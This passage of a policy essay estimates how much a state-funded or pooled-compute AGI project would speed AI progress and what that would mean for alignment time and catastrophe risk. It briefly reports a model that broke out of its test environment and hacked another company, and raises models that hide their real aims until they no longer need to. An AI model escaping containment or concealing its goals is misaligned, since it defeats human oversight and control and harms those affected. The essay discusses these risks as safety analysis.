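A merger without any spending would therefore increase the largest project's computing more than $250 billion of new chips would. After the merger, an Apollo-sized budget would raise the laboratories' combined computing by only about 30–60% in its first year. These estimates all start from uncertain figures for 2025, and the growth rates for 2026 are even less certain, so the merged figure could easily be three or four instead of 3.5.

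The ratio may fall a little over the next year, because a government gains less by merging the companies as the leader's share of computing grows. Dean expected the leading laboratory's share of the world's computing to rise from 5–10% in early 2025 to as much as 20% by the end of 2027. In the same forecast, China, smaller American users and the rest of the world use 35%, which leaves the large American technology companies with 65% at most. If the leader has 20%, pooling all of their computing would give the project no more than 3.3 times as much as the leader.

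OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A merger of laboratories would therefore not automatically include the chips they use. The merged project would take over their rental contracts and would need the cloud companies to renew them when they expired.

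The cloud companies also own many chips that no leading laboratory uses. According to Epoch AI, the five largest in the United States raised their share of the world's AI computing from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. A project that took all of these companies' AI computing would have at least six times as much as OpenAI, but would also shut down services that other businesses depend on.

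Google could do much of this by itself. It owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million. Giving DeepMind the rest would have tripled its computing and left it with four-fifths as much as all five laboratories combined. Google chose instead to rent some chips to other firms and use others to run its own products. A company that expected a threefold increase in computing to bring AGI years closer would probably have chosen differently, unless it could not afford to lose the revenue. A government would face the same cost but could pass it on to taxpayers.

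### The state as a backstop

The best argument for state money in 2026 is that private money might run out. In the twelve months to September, the four companies had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, 70% less than in the previous twelve months. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Raising the four companies' spending from $730 billion to $1 trillion would take $270 billion, more than four times what they had left, so they would have to earn more or borrow.

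The largest cloud companies are already borrowing heavily. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others.

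Some of the borrowing doesn't appear in the companies' capital expenditure. Meta has agreed to provide only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2028 and 2029. Other investors have to provide the remaining 80%, and they could refuse to finance the next site if they began to doubt that AI would earn enough.

There is little sign of a shortage for now. Goldman Sachs tracks indicators that tend to move before AI investment does, such as imports of chip-making equipment and chip rental prices. In August, all of them were near the top of their range since 2022. It also notes that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5% of GDP, so today's level isn't unusual. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of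 September. Such commitments would keep spending up for a while after investors lost confidence, but they would also put Google under more strain.

If a slump came, it could be quick. Slok points out that AI investment is growing by about 0.85% of GDP a year and could shrink just as fast. That is about $270 billion a year, slightly more than an Apollo share, so an Apollo-sized programme could replace most of what companies cut in the first year. By the end of the second year the gap would be about $540 billion, and the same programme would cover less than half of it.

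State money would also buy more in a slump than it does today. Chip makers and builders would have spare capacity, so prices would probably fall and the government would no longer be outbidding the companies it wanted to help. Each extra unit of computing would shorten timelines more than during a boom, because private training runs would be growing more slowly.

A government could support the companies without buying chips itself, for example by guaranteeing their loans. If it expected to lose 10 cents on every dollar it guaranteed, $125 billion would cover the expected losses on $1.25 trillion of lending, enough to fund a year of private investment at the level expected in 2027. But a slump would probably start because AI had earned less than investors hoped, and losses might then be much higher than 10%.

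AI research might continue without a rescue. Chips would still work after their owners went bankrupt, and somebody would buy them cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for a good deal of computing from their own revenue, which grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. A slump would therefore slow the growth of computing more than it cut the amount in use. The laboratories that depended most on investors would suffer most, and their staff and chips might end up at stronger rivals, which would consolidate the industry without the state arranging it.

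Politicians would also find a rescue hard to defend if the companies had just spent $2 trillion on data centres. Congress might ask for shares in return, as governments often do when they rescue banks. A financial crisis could then bring about the public stakes that Sanders and the administration discussed in 2026, and the government would own part of the AI industry when its money had the greatest effect on the pace of research.

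## 2026: how many months extra compute would save

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. Berg and Ho's state project would finish a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, at least 2,000 times the compute used to train each of those models.

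If companies' training runs grew fourfold a year, they would take five and a half years to grow 2,000-fold. Taken literally, the formula for a single jump in compute would therefore put the state project five and a half years ahead of Anthropic. But Anthropic had enough chips for much larger runs and chose to use them in other ways, so a lead in run size is probably a poor guide to when AGI would arrive. A better estimate has to start from what a laboratory would do with more chips.

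The disclosure leaves some room for bigger runs. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the totals include the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. But they cover most models, not all. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He guessed that the next one, whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, which is still less than a hundredth of the compute in Berg and Ho's run. Other companies may also need more compute for similar results. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks the company trains more efficiently than its rivals.

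### Training runs and experiments

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute can matter this much even if training runs are small, because experiments also use research chips. A researcher with a new idea might train small models with and without it, compare them, and repeat the test at a larger scale if the result looks good.

By a rough calculation, training a released model takes only a small share of a lab's research compute. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it used half of them for research, as OpenAI did that year, and they ran at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 7.5×10²⁷ FLOP in a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take five days. Anthropic released several models in 2026 and presumably had some failed runs too, but most of its research compute must have gone elsewhere.

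Published models of AI progress make similar assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training takes a tenth of research compute, based on Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, starts with a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how laboratories allocate their compute, which would allow outsiders to check such assumptions.

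If a laboratory kept its current priorities, about 90% of any extra research chips would go to experiments. So a state project would gain mainly from finding better methods sooner, and only partly from larger models.

OpenAI's recent results, like those of the Claude Sonnet models, suggest that better pretraining is only part of what makes a model more capable. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, as Radar Digital reports. Gains in the finished models' measured capabilities did not speed up nearly as much. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's o3, which relied more on reinforcement learning, but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). Researchers disagree about why capability gains have not sped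 up as much as pretraining gains.

### What faster research tells us about compute

The best recent evidence on what speeds up research comes from inside Anthropic. METR researchers spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining employee surveys and data on staffing, training compute, and the performance of released and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

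The doubling could be between 1.1-fold and 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

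A one-off jump in training compute can look like a lasting acceleration. Todd raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* after Anthropic's Mythos model did unusually well. Mythos cost customers about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A jump of that size brings later capabilities forward, but the company can't repeat it every few months. State money spent on one giant training run would also produce a jump that couldn't be repeated every few months.

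Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. This is the same Ajeya Cotra who wrote the 2020 forecast based on biology. She now works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study. Her steps are:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
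2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute has not increased faster than usual, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or fourfold to ninefold.
3. As researchers find the easier improvements, the next ones take more work, so the speed-up today probably has to be around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. Cotra says a substantially larger or smaller gain is plausible.

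To double the pace of progress with the same labour, a state project would have to give researchers four to nine times as much compute for experiments. Even if an Apollo-sized purchase went entirely to the leading laboratory's research, it would multiply that laboratory's research compute by only three to five in the first year. AI agents have therefore already sped up Anthropic's progress about as much as the most generous state programme could speed up one company's.

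Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that METR credited AI agents with too much of the company's speedup. A company whose researchers can test ideas faster has a strong reason to buy them more chips, so labour and compute probably rose together. In Tadepalli's formula, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If a laboratory doubles both, progress doubles, and on a logarithmic scale 45% of that increase comes from the chips. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra compute is counted. If that is right, compute for experiments has been more valuable than METR's headline result suggests, which strengthens the case for a state project.

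Tadepalli's formula gives a first estimate of what a project would gain. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to training compute and data. Suppose a state project adds chips only for experiments, and AGI would otherwise be two years away. An Apollo share would raise the whole industry's spending 1.34-fold, which would speed up algorithmic progress by 14% and overall progress by 8–11%, saving about two months. Pooling chips to give the leader 4.5 times as much compute would roughly double the pace of algorithmic progress and save nine to ten months.

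These numbers could be too low if chips are becoming the scarcer input. Tadepalli's exponents are fixed, so doubling the chips gives the same proportional gain whether researchers are fast or slow. But if agents can propose ten times as many experiments as before, many will have to wait for chips, and extra chips should help more than the formula implies.

### Reading a forecast of delays in reverse

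Whitfill and colleagues studied the opposite question, how much later AI milestones would come if compute grew more slowly. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves as laboratories run experiments, but each further improvement takes more compute to find. Because research compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

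growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, the length of the software tasks AI can complete. OpenAI's own 2025 forecasts have its compute growing more slowly from about 2028. On those forecasts, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests.

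Conversely, a government that paid to keep compute on its old trend after 2028 could bring those milestones forward by four to seven years. This is a much larger acceleration than any other in this section, but it is possible only if private spending slows as OpenAI expected, and the government would have to fill a gap that widens every year.

A one-time increase in compute has a smaller effect. To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large AI models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which use nearly the same algorithms at every size. Doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%. In their model, a lasting 10% increase in experiment compute eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 9.5%. The gain falls to about 3% if experiments also depend on researchers' labour, which has about two-thirds of the weight in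 an estimate for OpenAI that the paper cites.

The savings below come from applying those figures to the sizes of state project that seem possible, assuming the time horizon doubles every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues did not make this calculation.

| Increase in compute | Larger training runs only | Experiments too, limited by researchers | Experiments too, limited only by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
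| 1.17× (Manhattan share) | 0.7 months | 0.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 1.34× (Apollo share) | 1.3 months | 1.8 months | 2.6 months |
| 4.5× (pooled chips) | 6.9 months | 9.1 months | 13.4 months |

The last column is close to what the simple formula gives at fourfold growth a year, because in both, all progress comes from compute. Pooling saves only about five months if algorithms improve tenfold a year with or without the project, so the difference in savings depends almost entirely on whether more experiments produce better methods.

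The largest models in the two families did slightly worse than a straight line predicted, so each further doubling of compute may add less capability than the one before. Private companies would face the same diminishing returns, so a jump in effective compute would still save however long they would have taken to reach that amount. Diminishing returns in research itself do reduce the saving, because ten times as many experiments don't find improvements ten times as fast.

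The evidence behind this model is thin, since it comes from two families of models and a benchmark that no longer measures the best systems well. *My picture of the present in AI* says that the old time-horizon test has mostly saturated at 50% reliability. Progress may also have sped up since the study. If Anthropic's doubled pace held across the industry, every saving in the table would halve, because companies would take half as long to catch up with the project.

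Whitfill and colleagues also rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI so quickly that research speeds up without more chips. Gan's model covers the period when this feedback would matter most.

### Gan's takeoff period

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the takeoff period, which is the time between two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which is somewhat beyond the usual meaning of AGI. Gan sets it at 18 months for a laboratory running at full speed. That figure is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the model's numbers illustrative.

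Capability rises from 0 to 1 over the period. Its speed at any moment is:

speed = research productivity × (research compute)^ε

Research productivity rises tenfold over the period because more capable models are better at research. The exponent ε measures how much extra compute helps. Gan sets it at 0.5, so speed rises with the square root of compute, and a laboratory needs four times the chips to work twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, so the part of the speed that comes from compute doubles every year.

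The speed formula gives an equation for the length of the period, *T*. Gan uses it to ask what happens when a laboratory changes the share of its compute that goes to research. Multiplying all the compute by *m* and keeping the share fixed has the same effect, so with Gan's numbers the equation becomes:

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / √m

With *m* = 1, *T* is 18 months. For an Apollo share, *m* is 1.34 and √m is 1.158, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.83 / 1.158 = 2.58 and *T* is 12 × log₂(2.58), or 16.4 months. A Manhattan share (*m* = 1.17) gives 17.1 months, and pooled chips (*m* = 4.5) give 10.8 months. Gan does not model a state project, so these results come from putting the multipliers into the equation.

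Fourfold compute makes research twice as fast, but it shortens the 18-month period to 11.2 months rather than nine. Private compute keeps growing throughout the 18 months, and a laboratory that finishes early misses some of that growth. Gan shows the same effect in the other direction. A laboratory that halves its research share takes 22.1 months, a delay of only about four months, because it does more of the work later, when it has more chips.

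Nobody has measured the exponent for research at this stage. The table shows the months saved if it is lower or higher than Gan assumes, keeping the 18-month baseline. Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 gives almost the same results as 0.5. The table includes a column for 3.5 because pooling the five leading American laboratories today would have roughly that effect.

| Exponent (ε) | 1.17× compute | 1.34× compute | 3.5× compute | 4.5× compute |
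|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 months | 1.0 months | 4.0 months | 4.7 months |
| 0.5 (Gan) | 0.9 months | 1.6 months | 6.2 months | 7.2 months |
| 0.75 | 1.1 months | 2.0 months | 7.6 months | 8.8 months |
| 1 | 1.2 months | 2.2 months | 8.5 months | 9.9 months |

Even if research sped up in full proportion to compute, an Apollo share would save only a little over two months. The exponent on compute matters much more for pooling, changing the estimate by up to five months. The project would also save more time if the takeoff period were longer. An Apollo share would save 2.2 months and pooled chips 10.7 months if takeoff lasted 36 months without the project, compared with 1.0 and 4.2 months if it lasted nine.

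The two smaller multipliers overstate the state's effect because they ignore crowding out. The response of server shipments to spending in 2026 suggests that an Apollo share would increase the industry's compute by only 9%, which would save about two weeks.

The estimate of 1.6 months also assumes that the project stays the same fraction ahead while private compute doubles every six months. Private compute would grow eightfold over 18 months, so a single purchase that added 34% at the beginning would add only 4% by the end and save about three weeks.

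Gan's equation leaves out the possibility that AI might improve its own software fast enough to keep accelerating on existing hardware, which would change the value of extra chips. Davidson describes a common test for this, which divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If the ratio is high enough, each improvement makes the next one easier to reach and progress keeps accelerating without new chips, leaving a state project very little time to help. If the ratio is lower, progress fizzles out when companies stop adding compute, and a government able to keep adding it could determine how soon AI reaches the end of the period. Davidson thinks companies could publish data that would help settle which case applies.

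### Chips that arrive too late

The project's extra chips can speed up AGI only once they are running. If AGI would arrive on date *D* without the project, and the chips start running on date *S*, they can save at most *D* − *S*. The real saving is much smaller, because the remaining work still takes time.

In Gan's model, delivering the extra chips late removes a large part of their benefit. The table assumes that takeoff lasts 18 months and that the chips arrive some months after it begins.

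| Chips start working | Apollo share (1.34×) saves | Pooled chips (4.5×) save |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.6 months | 7.2 months |
| After 6 months | 1.2 months | 5.3 months |
| After 12 months | 0.7 months | 2.9 months |
| After 15 months | 0.4 months | 1.5 months |
| After 18 months | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose the takeoff began in January 2027 and would end in July 2028 without a state project. A project funded in early 2027 would not open its first new site until late 2028, too late to shorten the takeoff. If the government instead pooled existing chips by July 2027, it would save a little over five months. Pooling might also interrupt research while engineers combined the companies' systems. If research stopped for the first three months and then continued with 4.5 times the compute, the saving would be 5.6 months instead of 7.2.

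Some current forecasts are even earlier. Cotra says that if the acceleration METR found keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the same findings to mean that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, is less than a year away. METR's researchers saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But both forecasts extend a trend that METR measured mainly on tasks with clear answers, and real research is less clear-cut. John Crox's update of Cotra's 2020 model pointed to 2030 for transformative AI.

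| Milestone and date without a project | State-funded chips that would be running in time |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence, November 2027 (Cotra's naive extrapolation) | None from new sites, only chips taken from other users |
| Transformative AI, 2030 (Crox) | New sites from late 2028, and some extra chip production from 2029 |
| Month-long software tasks at 50% reliability, 2033 (Whitfill and colleagues, if compute slows) | All of these, plus new American chip plants from 2031 or 2032 |

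If AGI is due on the earliest of these dates, building anything new would not shorten timelines. If it is due in 2030, an Apollo-sized programme might save a month or two, since its first new chips would have more than a year to contribute. New factories would have time to matter only if AGI is due well into the 2030s, and forecasts that late depend on private investment slowing down.

A government in a hurry would gain more by changing how companies use their existing chips than by buying new ones. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory uses 45% of its compute to serve customers. Moving all of that to capability research would increase its research compute 1.9-fold and shorten the takeoff period by 3.4 months. That is about twice the saving from an Apollo-sized purchase, with no wait for delivery. Pooling the companies' chips as well would save 9.6 months in total.

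The state could pay companies for the lost sales. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, so a Manhattan share would have more than covered the payments. Their revenue has been growing quickly, and the amount owed would be higher now. Gan's model does not count the harm to customers who would lose the companies' services.

A new government laboratory would make slower use of the same chips, because its staff would first have to catch up with the leading companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the takeoff model to two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning the leader's methods. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. A state laboratory that started six months behind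 would therefore need at least four months to catch up, even with equal compute and a rival that had stopped. Private laboratories would keep advancing, so the project could bring AGI closer only if it had considerably more compute than they did.

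## What an earlier date would mean for alignment research

Pooling the leading American laboratories' chips might shorten the takeoff period by about seven months, and an Apollo-sized budget might shorten it by a few weeks. Either change would leave less time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The lost time would matter most if more people, more chips or better AI could not speed up that research.

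### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, distinguishes between parallel and serial research. Parallel work can be divided among many people, so a thousand researchers can test a model for dangerous behaviour faster than ten can. In serial work, each step depends on the result of the one before. If it takes a year to find out that a theory is wrong, adding people won't let work on its replacement start sooner. A state project could pay for more parallel work, but if it brought AGI forward by seven months, everyone doing serial work would lose seven months.

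Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects alignment to involve a lot of serial work. He gives his reasons in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- Researchers can't rely on finding faults and fixing them, because a capable model might hide its real aims until it no longer needed to. OpenAI could learn from a model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, because people saw what it had done.
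- Companies may change how they train AI several times before they reach superintelligence. After each change, researchers might have to stop and redo earlier work, and these delays add up.
- Training a model safely may take extra time or computing, much as a safe car costs more to build than one without seat belts.

Kokotajlo thinks three months is far too short and that even a decade might not be enough for human researchers alone.

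Other alignment work needs strong models. Kokotajlo hopes to train honest AI researchers that match top human experts, then run huge numbers of them on alignment at 100 times human speed. One month at that speed equals more than eight years of human thinking, so AI could shorten some serial work too, though experiments and human checks would still run at normal speed. This research can't begin before the models exist, so getting them earlier would not harm it if developers then waited for the results. But a project racing to AGI would also shorten the time between models good enough to help with alignment and models too powerful to control.

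### What a month of safety research is worth

The takeoff model that gave the seven-month estimate also covers risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines a catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The danger at any moment is:

danger per month = (danger of using the current model + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Safety knowledge, *S*, grows as researchers work. A month of research at the usual level of effort adds 0.086 to *S*, which reduces all later danger by 8.3%. *H* is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

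Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research achieves, so Gan estimated it from two judgements by the AI Futures Project. The group put the probability of catastrophe at 75% if AI development continues at full speed and about 40% if the government caps each company's risk. Gan treated the lower figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk that much. Other forecasts of the danger are lower. Gan cites one group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5–10%.

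Most of the danger in this model comes in the last 3 of its 18 months. AI speeds up its own development, so capability reaches the halfway point only after 15 months, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes after that point. The chance of catastrophe is about 0.5% a month at the start, and by the end it is so high that a full month at that level would bring a 70% chance.

Safety research is therefore most valuable early, because it reduces the danger from every later model. An extra month at the start takes 0.117 off a total *H* of 1.39. The benefit shrinks over time and disappears just before month 16. After that, waiting another month raises *H*, because the company is already using a dangerous model and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

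Most of the time lost by pooling chips would come from this valuable early period. With 4.5 times the compute, the first half of the takeoff would last 8.7 months instead of 15.1, and the second half would last two months instead of three.

Stronger models might make later safety research more productive, which would change the best time to pause. Gan tested a case in which a month of research achieves three times as much by the end as at the start, and half of early knowledge becomes useless for later models. The best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9, but this cuts the risk by only 3 percentage points more than pausing at the start (48 instead of 45).

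### Losing seven months

In an 18-month takeoff, safety knowledge reaches 1.55, enough to remove 79% of the danger from the final model. If pooled chips shortened the takeoff to 10.8 months, knowledge would reach only 0.93 and remove 60%, leaving nearly twice as much danger in the final model.

The table shows the overall risk when the multipliers for a state project go into Gan's equations. Gan does not make this calculation. The last column starts from a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%.

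| Scenario | Takeoff period | Safety knowledge at the end | Risk, starting from 75% | Risk, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state project | 18 months | 1.55 | 75% | 25% |
| Apollo-sized purchase (1.34× compute) | 16.4 months | 1.41 | 78% | 27% |
| Pooled chips (4.5× compute), used for speed | 10.8 months | 0.93 | 87% | 35% |
| Pooled chips, with the extra compute used for safety | 18 months | 3.07 | 32% | 8% |

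The risk rises by less than the loss of knowledge alone would cause, because a shorter takeoff also gives a dangerous model less time to do harm. In the last row, the project does as much capability research as the leading company would have, uses the same 45% of its compute to serve customers, and puts the rest, about 44% instead of 5%, into safety. This is much safer than having no project, but AGI arrives no earlier.

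### Whether more chips could replace lost time

These figures are biased against a state project in one respect, because Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. Under this assumption, a project with 4.5 times the chips and the same 5% share would do 4.5 times as much safety computing but learn no more from it each month.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also tests an alternative in which half of safety learning grows with the square root of the amount of compute. The other half, which includes what a company learns from watching its released models, still needs no dedicated compute. Because compute keeps growing during the takeoff, the risk without a project falls from 75% to 59%.

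Under this assumption, pooling would raise the risk only from 59% to 63%. Extra chips would speed up the compute-driven half of safety research as much as they speed up capability research. By the time a given model arrived, researchers would have learned as much from experiments as they would have without the project. They would lose only the learning that depends on time passing, so the loss of safety knowledge would be 0.31 instead of 0.62.

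In this model, whether acceleration is dangerous depends on the share of safety learning that needs only time, the closest equivalent to Soares's serial research. Pooling chips for speed raises the risk if that share is above about a third, and lowers it slightly if the share is smaller, because the dangerous period is shorter. Kokotajlo's account suggests a share well above a third, but that is a judgement about unfinished research.

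### The objections to racing

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, answered the US-China Commission's proposal the day after it appeared. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called an AGI race "a suicide race". His argument has four steps:

1. A system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly.
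2. Nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, or how to give it human values reliably.
3. Countries in a race would have no time to solve these problems, and they would have strong reasons to hand decisions to the AI.
4. The winner would therefore end up with an uncontrollable system, possibly in charge of its nuclear and financial systems, and would be less secure than before.

Tegmark wants the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science and defence instead. A state project would affect only the third step of his argument, which holds only if the project is in a close race. The second step is a reason to delay only if researchers could solve alignment with more time, and Tegmark does not estimate how much time they would need. He also overstates how much experts agree, since many researchers think a catastrophe is possible but unlikely.

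Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, avoid that dispute by starting from the beliefs of people who want to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing is dangerous in three ways.

**War.** Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman think rivals would have reason to attack such a project, because it could undermine their nuclear deterrents. The paper gives three ways an attack might be avoided. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its buildings, electricity use and supply orders would be hard to hide. Rivals might believe they could win, but only if the race were too close to leave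 anyone time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

A country could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely quickly, because slower progress would give other countries time to catch up. Such rapid improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling AI, and methods that worked on earlier systems might fail on much stronger ones.

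Forethought fears that a small group could use a single project to seize power, and that concern applies here too. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes this more likely because it requires speed and secrecy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same.

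Much depends on the 2 points assigned to winning alone. If a government expected to control its AI and valued winning alone at 9 points, it would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too. Above 10 points, it would always race. Katzke and Futerman also consider a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Their model predicts that the United States would go ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if inspections could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

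The argument is strongest against a project that openly seeks military dominance. A state programme that brought ordinary progress forward by a month or two would not give anyone a decisive advantage, and it would threaten other countries much less.

### How a state project might reduce the risk

Supporters of a state project most often reply that a project far ahead of its rivals could use its lead to slow down and work on safety. The last row of the risk table shows how much this might achieve. But this requires a real lead, and Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States is only four to eight months ahead. If American development stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. Espionage and political pressure to keep going, both of which Forethought raised in 2024, could also use up the lead.

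Even then, the project could use each month of its lead either for safety or to reach AGI sooner. This reply therefore supports pooling chips but not a crash programme.

Another reply is that merging the laboratories would end racing at home. Gan compares three competing laboratories with three that agree on one pace. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of leading the market but bears only a third of the extra danger it creates. When the three race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk is 75%. If they agreed on the pace that was best for them as a group, it would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%. If they could delay by no more than a year because they feared a foreign rival, the risk would be 47%.

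This reply holds only if the merged project stops racing, including against China. A limit on research could do the same without a merger, but only if it covered every laboratory. Gan finds that one laboratory slowing down alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk, because its rivals keep going. The benefit again comes from taking longer, so a merged project that went faster would lose it.

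The last reply concerns compute overhang, meaning existing computing capacity that nobody yet uses for the largest training runs. If companies keep buying chips while AI development is delayed, somebody could later use them all at once, and progress would be very sudden. Using the chips early might spread the change over a longer period.

Gan's equations support the worry that waiting would lead to a faster takeoff. They imply that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would delay its end by only about five months, because compute would quadruple during the pause. The dangerous second half would then last about two months instead of three.

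But pooling chips also suddenly gives one project a large amount of compute. Suppose a project with 4.5 times the leading company's compute began the takeoff seven months earlier than that company would have. The company's compute would have grown about 2.2-fold in those seven months, so the project would still start with about twice the compute the company would have had at the start of its own takeoff. The project would have to begin more than 13 months early to start with less than the company would have. Buying new chips would be worse, because it would add to the stock that somebody could use later.

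### Safety rules for a centralised project

A government that went ahead anyway could write safety requirements into the project's budget. The simplest would be a minimum share of compute for safety research. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Gan calculates that raising safety's share of all compute from 5% to about 15%, by taking the extra compute from customers, would cut the risk from 75% to 58% without delaying any model.

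Spending more of the safety compute early would work better. In the best schedule Gan found, safety gets more than a third of all compute at first, then gradually less until it returns to 5% at the halfway point of capability. The risk falls to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Customers would lose services worth about two months of normal use during the takeoff.

Such a rule works only if somebody can check how the project uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system for companies that a state project could adopt:

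1. The developer records every computing job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. It sorts the jobs by purpose. Any research that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also helps safety.
3. It publishes a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Dean and Larsen think that the basic system would be too easy to cheat but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. A secret project could not publish its figures, though it could show them to auditors with security clearance. Secrecy would still prevent outside researchers from finding mistakes in its safety methods.

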